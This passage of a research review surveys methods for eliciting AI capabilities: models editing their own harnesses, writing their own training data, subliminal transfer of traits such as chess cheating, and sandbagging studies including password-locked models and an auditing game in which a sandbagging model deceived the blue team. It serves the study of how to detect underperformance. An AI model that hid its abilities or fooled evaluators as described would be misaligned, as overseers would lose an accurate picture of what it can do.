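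Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, looked more closely at what such edits achieve. They ran the same loop for eight programming languages and three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), again with the same model solving the tasks and editing the harness. In each of the 24 combinations, the model had three rounds to improve its harness on 20 software repairs, and the researchers then tested it on 50 others. For each edit, the model had to predict which tasks the edit would fix and which it might break. If the next round contradicted the prediction, the loop could undo the edit.

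The self-edited harness beat a minimal one in most combinations. It matched or beat mini-SWE-agent, a widely used harness written by people, in 14 of the 24 combinations. But none of the three models made a real gain in Python, and GPT-5-mini gained little in any language.

Yang and colleagues explain both the gains and their absence by what they call recoverable execution defects. A model makes such a mistake when it could have succeeded by acting differently at a step it was already able to carry out, and when a general rule would have prevented the mistake. They built automatic detectors for three common ones:

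- The model edits a test file, which then clashes with the hidden tests and ruins an otherwise correct repair.
- It submits code that does not compile.
- It submits a repair without running the test that the repair was supposed to pass.

Code that would not compile made up 70% of the detected defects in C++ and under 10% in Go, so no single rule could account for the gains. In Python the models already avoided these mistakes. GPT-5-mini rarely made them in any language, and mostly failed because it could not find or fix the bug.

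They conclude that a harness closes the gap between what a model can do and what it does. If that is right, the loop brings out ability that was already there, as elicitation should, and it stops helping once the avoidable mistakes are gone. But "closes" is rather strong, because their detectors cover only a few kinds of mistake, and a model that can't find a bug with one harness might find it with better search tools. Changing the model also changed the editor, as they acknowledge, so GPT-5-mini may have gained little because it was bad at editing. This would weaken any argument that a model lacks an ability because the loop didn't improve its results.

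In the same study, Yang and colleagues moved finished harnesses from one language to another without changes. The harnesses still helped in 18 of 20 cases, but in 14 of the 20 they did worse than a harness the model had developed for the new language. General practices such as compiling before submitting carried over, but the commands and file layouts often did not.

### When better prompts make little difference

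Results from a mathematics contest are a reason not to expect too much from prompts. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports on an open model, gpt-oss-120b, entered in a contest with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model attempted each problem eight times, could run Python code, and submitted the answer that won a weighted vote. It averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs.

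Nitarach then tried giving the eight attempts different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards from the answer. Three mixtures of strategies scored 40, 40 and 38. A prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41, which looked like progress until two repeats scored 38 and 34. Meanwhile a smaller model from the same family, gpt-oss-20b, averaged 31.0 under the same conditions. Nitarach puts the effect of prompts at about two points either way, against eight points between the two models. (A few single runs with weaker strategies fell further, but the ordinary runs also ranged from 34 to 42.)

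Nitarach wrote these prompts, so the result doesn't show what gpt-oss-120b would have written for itself. It does suggest that a self-written prompt would have had little to fix. The model already had a sensible prompt and a working tool, and its attempts varied enough on their own that instructions to vary them added nothing.

The contest system had not reached the model's limit either. According to figures from the organizers, about 45.5 problems had at least one correct answer among 20 attempts, and about 49 had one among 100. The average voting score was about six points below the 20-attempt figure, because the model often produced the right answer but a more common wrong answer won the vote. A harness that could recognize correct answers might recover some of that difference, though Nitarach did not test one.

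### Misreading one's own failures

GPT-5.6 Luna, in Xu's experiment, is the clearest example of a cooperative model eliciting itself badly. In the first round, Luna added code that deleted old messages when a conversation became too long. The code could delete things the model still needed, including the user's request, so the model kept re-checking its environment and its runs became longer. Luna read the records, mistook this for useless repetition, and shortened the history further. Over the next three rounds, it cut what the harness kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Timeouts rose from 6% of runs to 31%.

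Luna scored 37.2 with its own harness and 54.8 with Codex. An evaluator who saw only the self-elicited score would have underestimated Luna by at least 17.5 points, even though Luna wasn't deliberately underperforming.

Stronger models made smaller mistakes of the same kind. Xu gave Sol two more rounds on a new benchmark, in which it learned to limit how many images it looked at and improved by 10 points on tasks with images. But a rule it added in the last round made one category of phone-app task impossible, and its score on that benchmark fell from 47 to 38. The practice tasks in that round included none from that category, so Sol could not detect the problem.

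Much of this was avoidable, because Xu never compared the new version's score with the old one's. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does. It first reruns an edited harness on the same practice tasks, then tries it on a separate development set if it improves. At the end, it keeps the version with the best development score. Its harnesses gained 9.0 points on GAIA2, the phone-app benchmark on which none of Xu's four models improved in the first five rounds. We can't attribute the whole difference to the checking, because the two experiments used different models and starting harnesses, and *AutoSaddler* does not require a model to edit its own harness. Park and colleagues also found that targeted changes worked better than unrestricted editing, which counts against giving the model as much freedom as Xu did.

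A model that knew its own abilities well would be less likely to make Luna's mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All were overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On multi-step tasks, several frontier models became more overconfident as they went along, and reasoning models did no better than others.

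Barkan and colleagues also found that the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, so the problem was the estimates. In a self-editing loop, an overconfident model might stop looking for improvements too soon or trust an edit it ought to test.

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), researchers asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. The request is somewhat contradictory, because a model that has to supply the correct answer should be able to give it again when asked, but no model objected for this reason. The models were also poor at predicting whether they would refuse a request.

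Both studies date from 2025 and provide no direct evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.3. A model in the loop also has an easier job than the models in these tests, because it can read records of what happened instead of guessing. But Luna had such records and still drew the wrong conclusion from them.

### How much the elicitor's strength matters

Xu and Yang and colleagues had each model edit only its own harness, so their results can't show what a different elicitor would have achieved. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the tested model fixed and varied the elicitor. They used theory-of-mind questions, about what a character in a story knows, believes or wants. Each elicitor received 195 questions with answers and could revise its harness any number of times before a final test of 3,900 questions.

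GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% with a plain prompt. It averaged 76% with harnesses written by various models and reached 91% with the best one, written by GPT-5.5. All 57 harnesses improved on the plain prompt. The table shows results for two tested models when every elicitor worked in the same coding tool, Cursor. Each figure for a model-written harness is an average of three runs.

| Who wrote the harness | Score of GPT-5.4-mini | Score of Gemini-3.5-flash |
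|---|---|---|
| Nobody (plain prompt) | 48.8% | 76.1% |
| Grok-0.1 | 56.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.6% (for itself) | not tested |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 71.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 81.3% | 87.2% (for itself) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 90.1% |
| People (UserHarness) | 93.9% | 94.1% |

For GPT-5.4-mini, this is strong evidence of a weak-elicitor ceiling. A tester who had only Grok-0.1 to write the harness would have measured the model at 56%, although the same weights could score above 90%. The number of times an elicitor tested its harness had almost no relation to the final result, so more feedback did not make up for a lack of skill. More thinking did help, as GPT-5.4-mini averaged 71% when Opus 4.7 wrote the harness at its lowest reasoning setting and 86% at its highest.

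GPT-5.4-mini performed respectably with harnesses it wrote for itself, but better on average with those written by other models. On Cursor, it scored 70.6% with its own and an average of 75.4% with 30 by other models. The difference was larger in OpenAI's Codex tool, 65.6% against 80.2%. Qian and colleagues call the other models stronger builders, but the Cursor group includes Grok-0.1, whose harnesses were much worse than GPT-5.4-mini's own.

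Gemini-3.5-flash was a much better elicitor than Gemini-3.1-Pro for GPT-5.4-mini, but about one point worse for itself. If models had special insight into themselves, we might expect it to do particularly well when writing its own harness. But luck makes the result hard to interpret. One of its three self-written harnesses scored 93.9%, the best result any model achieved for Gemini-3.5-flash, so the other two must have averaged about 84%.

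The human-designed UserHarness did better than any model's average harness. Its designers built it specifically for theory-of-mind questions, so they were not weak elicitors, but this result gives no sign that people had become the bottleneck.

### When the harness does the task

Some of these scores depend more on the elicitor than on the tested model. BigToM, one of the four benchmarks in the study, asks about characters who did or did not see something change. An elicitor that notices the pattern can write code that finds the relevant sentence and picks the answer without calling the tested model. One harness written by Opus 4.7 used code and fixed rules to answer practically every question in all four benchmarks, and scored 87.9%. Qian and colleagues recorded this as a result for GPT-5.4-mini, although that model contributed almost nothing to it.

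In GPT-5.5's 91% run, code and rules answered 86% of the questions. Across the runs for which the researchers had this information, harnesses that left less to the model tended to score higher (correlation 0.72). The gains for Gemini-3.5-flash are suspect for the same reason, since 96% of its average improvement came from BigToM. The harnesses slightly lowered its score on two of the other three benchmarks.

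Testing on held-out questions catches an elicitor that memorizes answers, but it does not solve this problem. The BigToM questions come from templates, so code that exploits a template also works on new questions built from the same template.

Such a score overstates what the tested model could do alone if a stronger model wrote the code. Self-elicitation avoids this problem because the tested model writes its own solver, so the result is entirely its own work. A model that can write a program to break into a server is dangerous even if it could not carry out each step by hand. But the score may still reflect a narrower ability than the benchmark's name suggests. In the runs with records, the harnesses GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself used code and rules for between 31% and 75% of the questions, and a model can find a pattern in 195 worked examples without understanding what people believe.

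Testers could report separately how the model did on the questions it answered itself. They could also forbid code that solves the task, though it is hard to decide which code counts. For example, a harness that pulls the important facts out of a story before the model reads it does part of the task and leaves the rest to the model.

### Weaker elicitors and strong models

GPT-5.4-mini was a weak model with a lot of room to improve. Safety testers care more about strong models, for which the evidence is mixed.

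In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve the harness of one fixed model. The elicitors practised on 160 tasks, and the researchers scored the resulting harnesses on 448 others. The fixed model scored 29.7 with its starting harness, 46.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 35.9 with that of Gemma-4-31B, the weakest elicitor. It scored 47.5 with a harness made by people. The gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks for which better harnesses had earned higher scores. The gains also depended heavily on the kind of task, with Sol gaining 33 points on search tasks and only 3 on office tasks.

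Huang and colleagues also report that the finished harnesses helped other solvers, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families. That suggests much of a good harness is not specific to one model, which would make it less important for a model to write its own.

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the elicitor's strength made almost no difference. They paired seven elicitors with three solvers, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, on three benchmarks of software repair and tool use. The elicitors ranged from Opus 4.6 down to Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. Averaged over the three solvers, the best and worst elicitors were at most 3.1 points apart on any benchmark. On SkillsBench, which tests whether a model can follow reusable written procedures, Qwen3.5-9B produced the largest average gain, 3.8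 points, compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6.

In one task, Opus 4.6 left out a step that filtered a stream of data, and scored 0.67. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 each read the records and then wrote instructions for such tasks. The two sets of instructions prescribed the same steps, and Opus 4.6 scored 1.0 with either set.

This counts against the idea that a strong model needs an equally strong elicitor, but there are reasons for caution. Opus 4.6 had little room to improve, gaining at most 2.6 points on the software benchmark, so even an excellent elicitor could not have stood out there. The average also includes Qwen3-235B, which gained up to 19 points on the same benchmark, so it influenced the result much more. Lin and colleagues let the elicitors edit only written procedures, plus prompts and stored notes on one benchmark, whereas elicitors in the other two studies could write a whole program.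 A small model may be able to write down a missing step but still be unable to design a good harness.

The small model was also helped by reading records of Opus 4.6 at work. A strong model's records may contain most of what an elicitor needs, including successful attempts and clear error messages. Noticing what went wrong could be much easier than doing the task. If so, the weak-elicitor ceiling would be higher than the elicitor's own ability suggests, at least when the records make failures obvious.

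### Does self-elicitation beat a weaker elicitor?

None of these studies compares weaker, equal and stronger elicitors on one frontier model, so they do not show in general how an elicitor's strength affects the result. Qian and colleagues come closest. In their tests, Gemini-3.5-flash did better with its own harnesses than with Grok-0.1's, and better still with those written by Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. One would expect that order if the elicitor's general skill is what matters, but Gemini-3.5-flash is a mid-sized model, and most of the gain came from a benchmark that code could solve. Lin and colleagues tested Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, with itself and six other models as elicitors. None of the six was stronger than Opus 4.6, and the weaker ones did about as well as it did.

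The gains that Xu and Yang and colleagues report are over minimal harnesses, which are deliberately bare starting points. Even a weak elicitor would probably have added a time limit and a cap on output, so beating these harnesses shows only that self-elicitation is better than making almost no effort. Harnesses by professional engineers are a more demanding comparison, and the best models matched them but did not clearly beat them. That is still a good result for a process that takes less than a day, and it makes self-elicitation easy to add to any evaluation of a cooperative model. Testers should keep the highest score from several harnesses, though, because Luna's example shows how far a self-written one can fall short.

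All of this work also relied on graders that could recognize success. No experiment here had people of limited skill elicit a model on a task they could not grade. A self-eliciting model could have a large advantage on such a task, but it could also go wrong as Luna did, with no reliable grade to reveal the mistake.

The worked example in the theory section assumed that self-elicitation finds a willing model's dangerous capability 90% of the time and that an outsider finds it only 60% of the time. If Lin and colleagues' result holds more widely, the real difference may be much smaller, and testers could have a weaker model that they trust edit the harness. The untrusted model would no longer control the search for its best harness, but it could still fail tasks on purpose, and the weaker model would be editing based on records of those failures.

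## Experiments with cooperative models that write their own training data

Unlike editing a harness, training changes a model's weights, so it might bring out an ability that no prompt or harness could. Training can also make a model worse, so a model that writes poor training data for itself could end up looking less capable than it did at the start.

Researchers have let cooperative models supply their own training data in three main ways. People still provide part of what each method needs.

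| Method | What the model provides | What people or software provide |
|---|---|---|
| Training on successful attempts | Attempts at the tasks | The tasks, and a checker that accepts or rejects each attempt |
| Training on self-written exercises or notes | The exercises or notes | A way to check answers, plus rules for a valid exercise or a text to take notes on |
| Training on self-assigned labels | A label for each example, such as "true" or "false" | The examples, the question that the labels answer, and rules about which labels contradict each other |

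As early as 2022, a method called STaR fine-tuned a model on its own worked solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer.

### Training on successful attempts

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, trained the openly available model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,484 software repairs. The model attempted the repairs, a program tested the results, and reinforcement learning made successful behaviour more likely. With the harness unchanged, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software problems, rose from 61.0% to 67.5%. All the training tasks came from Python projects, but the model also gained 2.1 points on a benchmark of nine other languages and 3.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which covers a wider range of engineering work.

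The same study compares this with training on demonstrations from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After fine-tuning on Opus's successful repairs of the same training tasks, Qwen scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified. On the other two benchmarks it scored 49.6% and 49.1%, below its scores of 54.2% and 58.3% before fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning are different methods, so the source of the data might not explain the whole gap. A closer comparison uses fine-tuning for both, in a version of the system where Opus also improved the harness. Fine-tuning on Qwen's own successes gave 70.5%, and fine-tuning on Opus's successes gave 67.2%.

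Demonstrations help a model only as far as it can imitate them. Opus's repairs were good, so the limit here was probably Qwen's ability to imitate them. Qwen wasn't hiding anything, but it still did worse after demonstrations than after practice, so testers who used only demonstrations would have underestimated it.

It is less clear how much of the gain was ability that the model already had. Wei and colleagues examined this for their full system, which alternates between training the model and having the model edit the harness. They gave the original and improved versions eight attempts at each problem. The improved version gained 13 to 17 points on problems that the original solved only some of the time, and 6.1 points on problems that the original failed all eight times. Those 6.1 points may not all be new ability, because the original might have solved a few of these problems with another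 eight attempts.

### Why practice needs some successes

Wei and colleagues used a common kind of reinforcement learning in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Training compares each attempt's reward, r, with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so the group contributes nothing to training.

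If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for one group of eight attempts and for 50 such groups.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 attempts | At least one success in 400 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | over 99.9% | 14 |
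| 1% | 7.7% | 98% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 33% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can do the task, and training could probably make it reliable. But two out of three training runs of 400 attempts would include no successes, and the learning curve in those runs would stay flat unless practice on other tasks happened to help.

Wei and colleagues used a method that draws extra attempts until a group contains both successes and failures, if possible. Even so, late in training with the original harness, usually between 11% and 17% of groups had no success. With the self-improved harness, 6.5% had none. A better harness can therefore help training as well as testing, because it makes the first success more likely.

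A flat learning curve at a low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it was unlucky, or that it is withholding the ability. Bad luck is the easiest to rule out. After about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.1%. But this limits only how often the model *shows* success. More attempts can't distinguish a model that can't do the task from one that deliberately fails every time.

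Withholding a capability works only if the model does it very consistently. If a model slips and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, a run of 400 attempts will almost certainly contain a success, and training will reinforce it. Experiments on models that researchers have trained to underperform can test whether models can avoid such slips.

### Setting its own exercises

A model that writes its own exercises can aim for ones it sometimes solves. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both set and solve programming exercises, starting from a single program that returns its input. Each exercise involves a program, an input and the output, and the model has to work out one of these from the other two. It may have to predict an output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

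For the exercises on inputs and outputs, the process works as follows:

1. The model looks at some of its earlier exercises and writes a different program and input.
2. Python runs the program to get the output. The software rejects programs that crash, give different outputs when run twice, or use packages that could damage the system.
3. The model attempts the exercise, and Python checks its answers.
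4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers and for setting useful exercises.

The setter's reward for an exercise is 1 minus the fraction of attempts that succeed, or 0 if they all succeed or all fail. An exercise that the model solves once in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, and one it solves seven times gives 0.125. This pushes the model towards setting exercises that are hard for it but not impossible.

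Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems selected by people scored 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model trained only on coding exercises. The training seems to have brought out a general reasoning ability more than it taught mathematics.

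The gain is less impressive when compared with that from ordinary training, however. The experiment began with models that had not yet learned to act as assistants, and such models can do badly on benchmarks because they answer in the wrong way. The plain version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.8, while its developer's finished assistant scored 46.7. Ordinary training might therefore have achieved much of what the self-set exercises did.

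Stronger models benefited more. Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while Llama 3.1 8B, which started with an average of only 16.0, gained 3.2. This fits the hope that self-elicitation will improve as models do, but four small models are weak evidence about frontier models.

The main drawback for a safety test is that the model chooses what to practise. Any exercise of the right difficulty earns a reward, so a model could improve without practising the dangerous skill that testers want to measure. This could happen by accident or because the model deliberately avoided that skill. Testers could tell it which skill to practise, but they would then need a checker for that skill.

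### Writing its own study notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a short factual passage and asked it to list the passage's implications. They fine-tuned the model on the passage and these notes, then asked it questions with the passage removed. They also trained the model to write better notes over two rounds. In each round, it wrote five sets of notes for each of 50 passages, and the researchers reinforced the sets that had led to the best answers.

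The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly in two tests, one where it learned a single passage at a time and one where it learned 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and its own notes, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
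| Passage and its own notes, after practice | 47.0 | 43.8 |

With one passage, the model's notes were at first worse than those written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. After practice they were about as good, since a difference of 0.7 points means little. With 200 passages, the model's notes were slightly better than GPT-4.1's from the start, and practice increased the lead. Training can evidently improve a model's skill at eliciting itself.

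That training required questions with known answers for every practice passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions too, but they did not test this. A model that wrote its own questions could make them too easy or leave out anything it was concealing.

The researchers also tried SEAL on visual puzzles from an early version of ARC-AGI, with a very small Llama model. The model chose how to transform the examples it had, for instance by rotating or flipping them, rather than writing new puzzles. It also picked settings such as how fast to learn. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before practice and 72.5% after, while settings designed by people succeeded every time. The comparison favours the human-designed settings, because the researchers had kept only puzzles that the small model could solve with good settings. The test also used only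 eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. Still, a tester who relied on the model's choices before practice would have missed most of what it could do.

Another problem was that the model's answers about earlier passages got worse as it learned new ones. Testers who let a model train itself on one skill should therefore measure other skills on a separate copy.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) continues this work and defines a self-edit broadly enough to include any code that changes the system, even its harness. In practice, both it and SEAL let the model choose only its training data and some settings, and a fixed procedure then updates the weights. This restriction helps testers because they can read the data and record the settings. A model that could rewrite the whole training procedure would be much harder to audit.

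### Labelling its own examples

People cannot write reliable labels for tasks they are bad at. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) avoided human labels by searching for a set of labels that, taken together, made sense to the model. Suppose the task is to mark solutions to mathematics problems as true or false. If the model has some grasp of correctness, it should be able to predict each label from all the others when the labels follow correctness. Random labels would be much harder to predict.

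The method scores a set of labels as follows:

U = αP − I

P measures predictability. For each example, the model is given all the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to that example's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The term I counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as true. The number α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. Without the contradiction term, the search can get a high score by giving every example the same label.

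The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 models, using the 8-billion-parameter version for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other tasks. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

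| Task | Benchmark's labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting correct mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting true answers to misleading questions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

In the task of choosing replies, each of the benchmark's training labels is one person's opinion, while the test labels are the majority vote of four people. On the other tasks, the model's own labels were nearly as good as the correct ones.

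The blog-post task is the clearest case of a weak-elicitor ceiling. Five people who tried it were right on 60% of test posts and 53.8% of the examples meant for training, where guessing would give 50%. The model reached about 80% with its own labels, but not when prompted with the human labels. It did reach 77% with GPT-4o's labels, so testers could have come close to this result by using another model.

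Wen and colleagues also made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as the model's own, but with errors placed at random. Prompting the model with these labels worked less well than prompting it with its own, apparently because its own labels matched a concept it already had.

The method fails when the model doesn't have the concept. The researchers invented a preference for poems that contain the word "sun" and asked the model to label the better poem in each pair. The result was no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect the word with quality. In an evaluation, this failure could be mistaken for inability, even though a short instruction or a few correct labels might have been enough for the model to succeed.

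All four tasks require a judgement, whereas a dangerous task usually requires an action. Wen and colleagues went from judgements to actions by using an early version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies, training a judge on those labels, and then using the judge's scores to train an assistant. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with a judge built from Anthropic's human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. The scores in this comparison came from another AI judge, so they are weaker evidence than the results of running tests on a program would be.

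U does not measure whether the labels are correct. If a model found popular opinion a more natural concept than truth, the search could settle on popular opinion and produce labels that agree with one another but are often wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains methods of this kind as regularization, which steers a flexible model away from answers that fit a few known examples but are otherwise implausible. It calls the full training pipeline semi-supervised, although the search for coherent answers uses no labels. Wen and colleagues could measure success because they had correct labels for the test. On a task that nobody can label, evaluators would not know whether the model had found the right concept.

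### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's outputs can also carry information that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model in its prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the prompt, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

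This is called subliminal learning. It worked when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. A model that trains on its own data is both teacher and student, so it always meets the shared-base condition.

Skills, as well as preferences, can pass from a teacher model to a student through unrelated training data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated everyday requests, after a filter had removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved at counting from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a student trained on answers from an ordinary copy of the model stayed at 26.6%. When the researchers limited training to one part of the network, the student reached 59.8%, compared with more than 95% for the teacher.

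They also transferred a conditional rule. The teacher had learned to answer in French if a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and none of the prompts with men's names. In a third experiment, a teacher that cheated at chess passed the habit on through numbers, and the student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before. In the French and chess experiments, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives the student more information than the text alone.

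Sandbagging is also a conditional habit, such as "answer badly if the question is about hacking", so a sandbagging model might pass it on through data that look harmless and contain no wrong answers. This would matter most if testers trained a clean copy of the base model on the suspect model's work, hoping to get its skills without its motives. If they trained the suspect model on its own data, the habit would already be there, and the worry would be that training preserves or strengthens it. Neither possibility appears to have been tested in published work, so for sandbagging this remains an inference.

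The effect is also fragile. In the open models that Nief and colleagues tested, it appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of replies when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, and in 12.9% when the test had no such instruction. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably.

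*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the basic finding but reports that the effect varied in strength with the trait, task and model, and was absent in one model, Ministral. The students that Dubiński and colleagues list as successes were all trained with LoRA, so their results do not contradict Nief's. Full fine-tuning looks safer on this evidence, but nobody has shown that it prevents every trait from being transferred.

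A model that grades attempts may also pass on its hidden preferences. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs and a judge model's scores, but it could still pick up the judge's hidden preference. The preference did not detectably transfer when the judge had the same preference but came from a different model. This is a reason not to let a suspect model, or a copy of it, grade its own training data. A program that runs tests is a better checker where one exists, and a judge with a different base model is probably the next best choice.

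Self-written data that pass a filter can also affect how a model behaves on kinds of input absent from the data. Reading the data for wrong answers or suspicious remarks is therefore useful, but it cannot show that the data are harmless.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether a model passes on sandbagging through the training data it writes. Researchers could train a model to underperform on one subject, have it write correct training data on another, and fine-tune a clean copy on that data. If the copy then did worse on the first subject than a copy trained on an honest model's data, the sandbagging would have carried over.

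## Experiments with models made to underperform

To test elicitation methods on an unwilling model, researchers take a model with a known ability, make it hide that ability, and measure how much of it each method brings back:

recovery = (score after elicitation − hidden score) / (full score − hidden score)

Suppose a model solves 75% of a set of problems normally and 35% when made to underperform. A method that raises the score from 35% to 65% recovers 30 of the 40 missing points, or three quarters.

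Demonstrations were by far the most reliable method, although we might expect changes to the model's internals to work best on an unwilling model because they need the least cooperation. Prompts need the most cooperation and, as we might expect, did badly. Demonstrations and rewards for the model's own attempts fall between the two in how much cooperation they need.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the design that most later experiments use. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a secret password and poorly when it does not. The score with the password shows that the model still has the ability, and researchers then test whether an elicitation method can recover that ability without the password.

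Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion weights on four tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining what was wrong with a program, and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used the same design to compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering (adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs). It also introduced a kind of model organism that was harder to unlock than an ordinary password-locked model.

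### An auditing game

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something, which real evaluators do not. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic therefore split into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged on at least one test, and the blue team had to work out which ones did.

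A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. An honest model could score no more than 5 points below the model it was made from, because otherwise nobody could be sure it wasn't hiding the difference. The red team could also give any model harmless quirks, such as switching languages while it reasoned, so that the blue team could not win just by noticing that someone had altered a model.

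The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, hacking competitions and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that any honest model was. It also had to give clear evidence for its accusations.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' work, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

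| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on several tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In its first report, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because it could win only by giving extreme figures, but this doesn't explain why it suspected all three honest models and trusted Cedar.

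Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that the red team had padded to look like a larger model. The blue team had the same Llama model as a trusted reference, but it expected a larger model to do better, so it found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious, such as repeating a command that had already failed. Evaluators who compare a new model with the trend of earlier ones could make the same mistake if the new model is merely weaker than the trend predicts.

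Reading the models' work had been more useful in an earlier trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort. The blue team was 91% confident that one of the two sandbaggers was underperforming on purpose, after finding programming errors that looked deliberate. The team was 49% confident about the other sandbagger and 30% or less about each of the three honest models. In the final game, the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's work, but an AI agent that examined Baobab's answers to the science questions reported "strong evidence of sandbagging", partly because Baobab's score was almost exactly 50%.

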